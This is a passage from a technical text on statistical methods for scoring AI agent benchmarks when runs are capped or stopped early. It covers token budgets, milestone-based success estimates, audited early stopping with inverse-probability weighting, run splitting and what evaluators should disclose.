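Dropping the unfinished runs inflates the score because long runs fail more often than short ones. It also makes the score mostly a measure of performance on easier tasks, since those account for most of the remaining runs. Counting unfinished runs as failures gives the score a clearer meaning, the share of tasks solved within the cap, but penalises slow agents more than fast ones. The learned predictors in the previous section are meant to avoid both errors by estimating the outcome of each unfinished run separately.

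### How fast success rises with budget

A cap does more damage where the completion curve is steeper. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Most of them work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models. They ran each model repeatedly with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens, and the scaffold summarised earlier work when the history grew too long.

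The table shows the average gain from raising the limit from its usual published value to the one used in the experiment. Where published limits vary, the starting point is the highest. The last column divides the gain by the logarithm of the increase in the limit, to put the benchmarks on the same scale.

| Benchmark | Tokens per run | Gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase, points |
|---|---|---|---|
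| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1M to 10M | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3M to 10M | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5M | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16M to 30M | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10M | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores were still rising for all six models as the limit increased, and the gain looks small only because the limit rose by little more than a third. On SWE-bench Pro, a cap of 16 million tokens barely lowers scores, but some published evaluations stop at 50 turns, or roughly 470,000 tokens. The FrontierMath slope is uncertain because the test used only twelve problems and the models differed widely.

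These curves can't fall, because a run counts as solved from its first correct submission and the models could submit many times. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, solve rates were lower on most of the benchmarks.

In cybersecurity, raising the budget keeps helping for longer. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a 2026 study with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. The average run with the larger limit cost around $10, so the main expense came from running many tasks repeatedly.

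A fixed cap affects long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens an agent needs grows as a power of the time a skilled person would take, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. AISI also estimated the best models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which they succeed 80% of the time. It was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. If tokens had been the only limit, this twentyfold increase should have lengthened the horizon at least twentyfold. The horizon grew only sevenfold, which suggests that the models were also failing for other reasons.

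The cap also affects how fast models appear to improve. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. AISI still uses the smaller cap for some comparisons because without it the models succeed too often for their horizons to be calculated. That is a reasonable way to make a test harder, but it produces much shorter horizons than the same models can reach with more tokens.

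To choose a cap, AISI and Irregular suggest looking at the cost per success:

cost per success at cap c = average cost of a run stopped at c / F(c)

The cost per solved task is high at very small step caps, where almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the cap rises, then eventually rises again as more of the money goes to stuck runs. The cap that minimizes this cost is sensible for someone buying solutions, but it is too low for someone measuring capability, because the agent may still solve new tasks above it at a higher cost per task.

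Readers often can't tell how much a cap has affected a published score. Of the 61 papers, model reports and leaderboards that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 69% didn't report a token limit, 77% didn't report a time limit and 93% didn't report a turn limit.

### Multiplying the success rates of stages

Caps don't help much when success is very rare. If an agent completes a task once in 10,000 runs, an evaluator who pays for 400 full runs has a 96% chance of seeing no success at all. Rates like this matter in tests of dangerous capabilities, and in 2024 Phuong and colleagues proposed a way to estimate them from shorter runs. They divided a task into milestones that the agent has to reach in order. For each stage, they started the agent from a prepared state that already contained the earlier work. The estimate is the product

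P(success) = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_k

where p_i is the chance of reaching milestone i from the state at milestone i − 1. Four stages with a 10% success rate give 1 in 10,000. Running each stage 100 times takes 400 short runs and gives a standard error of about 60% of the estimate. That is rough, but it is enough to distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on ten tasks that agents solved often enough for their success rate to be measured directly. Most of the tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and all had later steps that depended on earlier ones. GPT-4o, or GPT-3.5 on the easier tasks, made 100 full runs of each task and 100 runs from each milestone. The starting states for the milestone runs came from the agent's own runs that had passed the earlier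 milestones, whereas Phuong and colleagues had prepared theirs from human-written solutions.

The product was accurate when a full run counted as a success only if the agent gave the right answer at every milestone, in order. The true rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval for only one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, as in most benchmarks, the estimates were consistently too low because agents reached the right answer by routes that the milestones did not include. The true rate then fell outside the interval for seven tasks. The error is probably larger in coding, where an agent can often do the parts of a job in several orders.

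Phuong and colleagues also proposed a method called expert best-of-N for tasks in which the agent can't pass a single stage. At each step, the agent's model produces N possible actions, which the evaluator sorts from most to least probable. A human expert takes the first one that looks useful. If that is number i on the list, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)). Even if the expert takes the first action on the list, the factor is 1/2, so an agent that needs no help on a ten-step task gets an estimate of 1 in 1,024. In the tests by Højmark and colleagues, the estimates were too low on every task and had little relation to the true success rates.

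### Retries and shared causes

Even if the agent has to pass every milestone, the product of the stage pass rates can underestimate its chance of completing the task. Suppose a task has three stages and each attempt at a stage works half the time. If the stage tests end at the first failed attempt, the estimate is 0.5³, or 12.5%. If the agent can notice a failure during a full run and retry that stage once, it passes each stage 75% of the time and completes the task 42% of the time. The stage tests therefore need to allow as many retries as a full run would, which a tight step cap can prevent.

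Stages can also succeed or fail together. For example, an agent might interpret a request correctly in 30% of runs, passing both stages of the task when it does and failing both when it doesn't. If each stage is tested with a fresh agent, the success rate is 30% on each, and multiplying the two gives an estimate of 9%, although the agent completes 30% of full runs. Starting stage two from the agent's own successful stage-one runs, with their history, would avoid this error, because those runs already contain the correct interpretation and would all pass.

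### Repeated attempts that keep their progress

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, work out how much repeated attempts matter when an agent has never passed any milestone in testing. The answer depends on what a failure costs. If an agent has a small chance p of passing each of k milestones and makes B attempts, its chance of completing the task is approximately

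B × p^k if every failure sends it back to the start

(Bp)^k / k! if it keeps every milestone it has passed

An attempt here means one try at one milestone. The second formula grows much faster with B because the k successes the agent needs no longer have to come in a row.

One task used by Phuong and colleagues had four milestones. Two early Gemini models each made ten runs from every milestone and failed them all. Phuong and colleagues put the chance that a single complete trial would succeed below 1 in 2,700. Using the same record, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues found with 97.5% confidence that the chance of completion stays below 1% for at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start (185 with a computer-assisted proof), but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

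If the chances are equal at each milestone, the record is consistent with p as high as 8.8%. The table below uses that value, with exact probabilities because the approximations above fail when B × p is large.

| Attempts | Failure sends the agent back to the start | Agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.006% | 0.006% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| 30 | 0.15% | 27% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 98% |

A coding agent is usually closer to the right-hand column, because its files stay in place when a command or test fails. A small product of stage success rates may therefore be little reassurance about a run with a hundred chances to try again. These figures assume that p is the same for every attempt. An agent that can't do a stage will keep failing it, however many attempts it gets.

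The limits of 169 and 10 attempts also hold for an agent that adapts during the run, but only if its chance of passing a milestone never exceeds the chance measured in the stage tests, whatever happened earlier. This condition can't be verified from the stage tests, and shared causes like the one above violate it.

### Starting from imperfect work

All these calculations treat a prepared state as equivalent to one the agent reaches by itself. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Residual*, show how much the starting state can matter. They collected 198 states in which an agent had submitted its work as complete but the hidden tests still failed. Five other agents then attempted the same tasks from these states, with the original request and the existing work but no history and no hint that anything was wrong.

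On DeepSWE, the median state passed 98.4% of the hidden tests, and just over half of the states failed only one to three. A partial score would have made them look nearly finished. Yet when agents continued from these states, their success rates were 21 to 54 percentage points lower than when they started the same tasks from scratch, and the ranking of the agents changed. On TerminalBench, the drop was 21 to 35 points. Because each agent attempted the same tasks both ways, task difficulty can't explain the difference.

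The agents mostly trusted the earlier changes they found. In 59–88% of the failed DeepSWE runs, exactly the same tests were failing at the end as at the start, although the same agents passed most of those tests when they began with the original code. In one case, the agent looked through the earlier changes, ran the package's own tests and submitted without editing a file. It had passed all 11 of the failing tests when it began with the original code.

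The product in a milestone estimate can therefore also be too high. A human-written solution gives the agent a correct foundation for the next stage, but in a full run the agent may arrive there with a hidden mistake that the milestone check missed. SWE-Residual probably exaggerates the problem, since Li and colleagues chose only states that had fooled the agent that produced them, and an agent in the middle of its own run still has its history. Drawing the starting states from the agent's own runs and keeping that history removes most of this mismatch. But it requires runs that have already reached the milestone, and these are hardest to get on the tasks where evaluators need the method.

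## How to divide an evaluation budget between full and partial runs

An evaluator who stops runs early based on predicted outcomes can remove the resulting bias by letting a random sample of those runs finish and measuring how often the predictions were wrong. This works with any predictor, even a poor one, but it adds random error. For one agent on 500 tasks, the added error is usually larger than the bias, so finishing the sample mainly protects against a predictor that is badly wrong. Whether partial runs save money depends on how much of the variation in outcomes the prediction explains, compared with how much the run has already cost when the prediction is made.

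### A procedure for correcting the score

1. Before the first run, fix the predictor, its stopping threshold and a chance π of finishing, such as 20%.
2. When a run crosses the threshold, record the prediction f, which can be a label (1 or 0) or a probability.
3. Draw a random number. With probability π, let the run continue to its true result Y. Otherwise stop it.
4. Give a stopped run the score f and a finished one the score f + (Y − f)/π. Runs that never cross the threshold keep their true results.
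5. Average the scores.

The runs that cross the threshold but finish anyway are the audited runs. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, write the average as

score = (1/n) Σ [f_i + (ξ_i/π_i)(Y_i − f_i)]

where ξ_i is 1 if run i finishes and 0 if it stops. Since ξ_i equals 1 with probability π_i, the ratio ξ_i/π_i is 1 on average. The two f_i terms then cancel and leave Y_i, whatever the prediction was.

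Suppose the predictor gives a run a 70% chance of success, the run has a 25% chance of being continued to the end, and it would succeed if continued. Three times out of four, the run stops early and scores 0.7. Otherwise it scores 0.7 + 0.3/0.25 = 1.9. The average is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 1.9 = 1, the correct result. If the run would fail, the two scores are 0.7 and −2.1, which average 0 with the same weights. Individual scores can fall far outside the range from 0 to 1, but their errors cancel over many runs.

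Dividing by the chance of selection is called inverse-probability weighting. It also works without predictions, because a successful run that had a 20% chance of being selected to finish can count as five successes. When every stopped run has the same chance of selection, the formula becomes the mean prediction plus the mean error on the audited runs. Statisticians call this a difference estimator, and AI researchers have recently called it prediction-powered inference. A better predictor makes smaller errors, so the correction varies less.

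The guarantee holds only if every run has a known, non-zero chance of being allowed to finish. The runs stopped by EarlyEval, the predictor by Shi and colleagues, have no chance of finishing, so its errors on them can't be found from its output. The guarantee also fails if an evaluator finishes the runs that look interesting, because nobody knows what chance the others had. The evaluator also has to fix f and π before seeing the result, and the agent must not be able to tell that it is in the audited group.

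### The correction on 500 tasks

On SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval stops about 35% of runs, or 175 of 500. Shi and colleagues found that 95% of its labels were correct, so about 9 were wrong. False successes outnumber false failures by about 4, which makes the score about 0.8 points too high.

Now let the evaluator finish a fifth of the 175 runs, chosen at random. Each of these 35 runs stands for five, so every wrong label among them moves the score by 5/500, a full percentage point. With W wrong labels among the stopped runs, the correction has a standard error of about

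√(W(1/π − 1)) / n = √(9 × 4) / 500 = 1.2 points

Without the adjustment for having audited a fifth of a finite group, the correction's standard error would be 1.3 points. The correction therefore replaces a bias of 0.8 points with a random error that is typically larger. Ignoring the predictions and scaling up the successes among the 35 finished runs would be much worse, with a standard error of about 2.6 points.

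| Share of stopped runs finished | Runs audited | Standard error of the correction, points | Input tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | no correction | 33% |
| 10% | 18 | 1.8 | 29% |
| 20% | 35 | 1.2 | 26% |
| 35% | 61 | 0.8 | 21% |
| 50% | 88 | 0.6 | 16% |

The standard error is hard to estimate from so few runs. About one audit in seven would find no wrong labels, and the usual formula would then give a standard error of zero. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) advises having at least about 50 labelled cases before relying on a normal confidence interval, and recommends resampling methods for smaller samples. But resampling 35 correct labels also gives a standard error of zero. An exact binomial limit is safer. With no wrong labels in 35, up to 8% of the stopped runs' labels could still be wrong, enough to shift the score by almost 3 points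 if all the errors went the same way.

### When an audit is worth its cost

Adding runs shrinks the random error of the correction but doesn't reduce a bias of 0.8 points. At a 20% audit rate, the two are equal at around 1,100 runs. Pooling the audits of several agents also shrinks the random error. Across 16 agents with 500 runs each, the standard error of the average correction is only 0.3 points, so a shared bias of 0.8 points would be detectable. However, the pooled figure can't correct errors that differ between agents, and the previous section showed that EarlyEval's errors do.

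Close comparisons need a larger audit share. On TerminalBench, EarlyEval wrongly stopped about ten runs, with some 180 runs per agent, and these errors shifted a comparison between Claude Code and OpenHands by 3.4 points. Finishing a fifth of the stopped runs would give a standard error of about 3.5 points on the difference, which is as large as the shift itself. Finishing half would reduce it to 1.8 points. Using the same random draw for both agents also helps, because when both runs of a task cross the threshold, either both finish or both stop. If the predictor makes the same mistake about both runs, the corrections then cancel in the difference between the agents' scores.

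The best reason to audit a single agent is that nobody knows the bias in advance. The 0.8-point figure is an average over agents much like those the predictor learned from. In the earlier hypothetical about a stronger new agent, 7 or 8 of the 15 runs that the predictor stopped as failures would have succeeded. Letting three of the 15 finish would reveal at least one success about 90% of the time. Three runs are too few to measure the error, but one or two unexpected successes would be a good reason to finish the rest.

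### Which runs to finish

Auditing every stopped run with the same probability is simple, but it spends as much on a near-certain result as on a toss-up. If p is the predicted chance of success and the evaluator records p itself as the prediction, the expected squared error is p(1 − p). With c as the cost of the remaining steps, the smallest variance for a given budget comes from

π ∝ √(p(1 − p) / c)

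with any value above 1 cut to 1. The square root appears because a run adds p(1 − p)/π to the variance and cπ to the cost. At the best allocation, an extra dollar must reduce the variance by the same amount wherever the evaluator spends it, and this makes p(1 − p)/(cπ²) equal for all runs. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) gives the rule for equal costs, and the same argument extends it to unequal ones.

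| Predicted chance of success | Cost of remaining steps | Chance of finishing, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1.00 | 1 |
| 50% | $4.00 | 0.50 |
| 95% | $1.00 | 0.44 |
| 95% | $0.25 | 0.87 |
| 99% | $1.00 | 0.20 |

A run that is nearly certain to succeed can still deserve a high chance of being finished if it is almost over. The rule's overall gain is modest, however. Suppose half of the runs have a 50% chance of success and half have a 95% chance, each uses the same share of the budget to finish, and the budget is enough to finish 30% of them. The rule then gives a standard error 10% smaller than giving every run the same chance of being finished.

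Using a predictor to choose which runs to finish can also do harm when the predictor is overconfident. In a 500-run evaluation, if a run has a 1% chance of being selected to finish and is selected, a wrong prediction for it moves the score by 20 points. With a minimum selection chance of 10%, it moves the score by 2. *Generative Active Testing* (2026) reports large errors from very small selection probabilities, and *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) avoids them by mixing its selection rule with uniform sampling. A minimum matters most when the agent is much stronger than those the predictor learned from.

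### When a partial run is worth starting

So far the evaluator has had a fixed list of tasks and tried to spend less on it. When many more tasks are available, the money saved by stopping runs early can pay for new ones. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives the best way to split a budget between cheap ratings for every item and expensive ratings for some. The formula applies to agent runs if the cheap rating is a prediction made from a partial run and the expensive rating comes from finishing the run.

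Let s be the share of a full run's cost that the agent has spent by the time of the prediction, and r the share of the variance in results that the prediction explains (1 minus its mean squared error divided by the variance). The best fixed chance of finishing is then

π = √( s(1 − r) / ((1 − s)r) )

This is below 1 only if r is greater than s. Stopping therefore helps only when the share of the variance that the prediction explains is larger than the share of the cost already spent.

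| Cost already spent | Variance explained | Best share of runs to finish | Budget saved at equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 35% | 12% |
| 20% | 30% | 76% | 1% |
| 20% | 60% | 41% | 17% |
| 20% | 80% | 25% | 36% |
| 50% | 60% | 82% | 1% |
| 50% | 80% | 50% | 10% |

These savings are small at the accuracy that monitors reach. The hypothetical monitor from the first section, with an AUROC of 0.80 at the halfway point, explains 37.5% of the variance. If every step costs the same, half of a run's cost has been spent by then, and the evaluator should finish every run. If cost grows with the square of the run's length, only a quarter has been spent, and the best design saves 2% of the budget.

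EarlyEval does better because it stops a run only once it can predict the outcome confidently, and lets the other runs finish. For an agent that solves half of its tasks, the best plan is to finish about 40% of the runs that EarlyEval would stop and use the saved tokens to run new tasks. This gives the same precision with about 11% fewer input tokens. Requiring the score to be unbiased and equally precise therefore cuts the advertised 33% saving by two-thirds.

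A predictor can rely on the task alone in this setting, because only its accuracy matters. Such a predictor may be better, since it can be used before the run begins at no cost. A team testing a new version of an agent already has the old version's result on every task. If the two versions' results have a correlation of 0.8, about what Srinivasan and colleagues found for two runs of the same agent, the old results explain 64% of the variance in the new ones. Running the new version in full on 100 of 500 tasks, chosen at random, would then estimate its full score with a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with 4.5 without the old results. If the new version behaved very differently, the correlation would be lower and the gain smaller, but the estimate would still be valid.

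To get this gain, the evaluator has to scale the predictions by a factor λ, as Merad and colleagues describe. Good predictions get a λ near 1 and useless ones a λ near 0, so in large samples the estimate is never worse than one made without the predictions. In small samples the choice of λ is noisy, and *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) warns that an optimistic choice can make confidence intervals too narrow.

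### More tasks or more runs per task

Money saved on one run can also go towards a second run of the same task. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the variance of an average over M tasks with N runs each:

variance = τ²/M + q/(NM)

Here τ² is the variance of the success rate between tasks, and q is the average variance between runs of the same task. Extra runs of the same tasks reduce only the second term. If 80% of the variance lies between tasks, running every task twice instead of once reduces the total variance by 10%, and unlimited runs could reduce it by only 20%. Doubling the number of tasks halves the total variance.

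All this applies to an evaluator who wants to know how the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind. If the evaluator only cares about the tasks in the benchmark, the first term disappears and extra runs help a great deal. The table gives standard errors, in percentage points, for an agent that solves half of its tasks.

| Design | Total runs | For other tasks of this kind | For these tasks only |
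|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tasks, 1 run each | 500 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 500 tasks, 2 runs each | 1,000 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 tasks, 1 run each | 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 500 tasks, 10 runs each | 5,000 | 2.0 | 0.3 |

Treating every run as a separate task makes the standard error too small. In a simulated example by Milletarì and Kundu, with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the standard error was 7.3 points when they grouped the runs by task and 2.5 points when they pooled all 400 results. The pooled figure kept shrinking as they added runs, even though the evaluation still covered only 20 tasks. The standard error formula also assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the population of interest, which is doubtful for SWE-bench Verified because its 500 tasks come from twelve projects.

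If someone has to write and check each new task, a second run per task is better value than more tasks when preparing a task costs more than about eight runs (still assuming the 80% share). At $1.50 to $2 a run, that is only $12 to $16, so an evaluator who builds tasks by hand should usually run each one more than once. An evaluator choosing from an existing set should use more of its tasks before repeating runs.

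Repeated runs also provide information that single runs can't. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on a benchmark of about 500 business tasks. Training clearly raised the success rate of a single attempt. But there was no statistically clear change in the chance of at least one success in five attempts, so the training had probably made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve.

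### What has been tried on agents

Little published work applies these corrections to agents, and none seems to have used them to correct a benchmark score based on unfinished runs. In the nearest example, Merad and colleagues used a language model to judge whether an AI assistant had behaved unsafely in 568 finished conversations that experts had already labelled. The model flagged 65.5% of them and the experts about 52.5%. After correction with 100 expert labels, the confidence intervals contained the true rate as often as they should have, whereas intervals based on the model alone nearly always missed it. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) uses related methods to choose which benchmark questions a model should answer, but it doesn't stop an answer partway.

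Gill and colleagues tested forced completions with their monitor, Precog-RM, while training Qwen3-8B on customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. Precog-RM compares a run with labelled runs of the same task, which came either from the current training or from a different model's earlier runs. When it stopped a run early, the predicted result became the run's reward. The training method, GRPO, had the model attempt each task 16 times and reinforced attempts that scored above the group's average. Some versions required four runs in each group to finish.

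| Labelled runs | Threshold | Forced to finish, of 16 | Computation saved | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | – | 16 | – | 35.0% ± 3.6 |
| Current training | 0.8 | 4 | 10% | 35.6% ± 2.1 |
| Current training | 0.7 | 4 | 25% | 32.2% ± 2.8 |
| Current training | 0.7 | 0 | 36% | 32.8% ± 6.1 |
| Current training | 0.65 | 0 | 43% | 30.8% ± 3.0 |
| Collected beforehand | 0.8 | 0 | 47% | 31.9% ± 3.7 |
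| Collected beforehand | 0.7 | 0 | 63% | 28.3% ± 3.4 |

The ranges are standard deviations over three training runs, and the untrained model succeeded 20.8% of the time. Only the two rows with a 0.7 threshold and labels from the current training isolate the effect of forced completions. Forced completions reduced the saving by 10 percentage points and left success about the same. Results varied less with them, but three training runs are too few to rule out chance.

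The forced runs also didn't correct the bias. Gill and colleagues describe no reweighting, so each finished run counted the same as a predicted one, which dilutes the wrong rewards without cancelling them. With full correction, a run that failed after the monitor expected it to succeed would get a reward of 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. Rewards that large could easily make training unstable. Training may tolerate some bias because the model only needs to learn which attempts were better, while an evaluator needs an accurate average.

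Other training methods do apply the weights, but to parts of a run. *PS-PPO* (2026) cuts runs off at random points and divides each step's contribution by the chance of reaching that step, which keeps the average training update unchanged. *Not all tokens are needed(NAT)* (2026) does much the same and finds that the variance of the update grows as the chance of reaching late steps shrinks. An evaluator would face the same problem if runs could be stopped at random at several points, because the chances of continuing multiply. If half of the runs continue at each of two points, every run that continues past both has a weight of four.

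### Copying promising runs instead of stopping weak ones

When successes are very rare, an evaluator can apply the same weighting in reverse, copying runs that reach a milestone and counting each copy as a fraction of a run. This method is called multilevel splitting. Suppose 20 of 200 runs reach the milestone, and the evaluator continues each of them ten times from that point. If 10 of these 200 continuations succeed, each counts as a tenth of a run, so the estimated success rate is 1/200, or 0.5%. At that rate, 200 runs without copying would produce about one success on average.

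Like the milestone method in the previous section, splitting multiplies the success rates of stages, but it takes its starting states from the agent's own runs and keeps their history. If every run that reaches a milestone gets the same number of copies, a milestone that is a poor sign of progress makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. Copies of one run share its earlier mistakes, so ten successes from copies of the same run are much weaker evidence than ten from different runs.

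*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies an adaptive form of splitting to language models, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses a related method for rare single responses. Neither covers agent runs, but branching a run partway through is getting easier. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026), a training method that branches runs from saved states, needed 1.9 seconds to save a coding environment, while an average run took 182 seconds. Saving the state directly also avoids replaying old commands, the step that ruled out a quarter of the runs in Shen and colleagues' study.

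If the agent never gets past any milestone, there is nothing to copy. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, in this case, dividing the tests about equally among the milestones that limit the agent's progress gives the strongest guarantee for a given number of failed tests. The untestable condition described in the previous section still applies.

### What to disclose

A report on a truncated evaluation should let readers estimate how far the score might be from what full runs would have given. The example column continues the 500-task case with invented results.

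| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| What the score estimates | Success rate on these 500 tasks, one run each |
| Limits on each run | 100 steps, which the agent knew about; runs at the limit submitted their current patch |
| Predictor and its training data | Trained on 15 older agents' runs of the same tasks |
| Stopping rule | A 95% chance of success or failure, fixed before the first run |
| Runs that crossed the threshold | 102 predicted successes, 73 predicted failures |
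| How runs were chosen to finish | 35 of the 175, drawn at random |
| Wrong predictions among these | 2 of 20 predicted successes; 0 of 15 predicted failures |
| Score before and after correction | 70.8% and 68.8% |
| Standard error of the correction | 1.2 points |
| Saving, including the audit | 26% of input tokens, not counting the predictor's training |

Evaluators should also publish a file with each run's prediction, chance of finishing and result, if it has one, so that others can recompute the score. The standard error in the table covers only the audit. For an agent that solves half of its tasks, random variation between runs has a standard error of about 1.0 point, which brings the combined standard error to about 1.6. Evaluators can't estimate this variation from a single run per task, so they have to take it from repeated runs of a similar agent and say where the figure came from.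 For a ranking, the useful number is the standard error of the difference between neighbouring agents.
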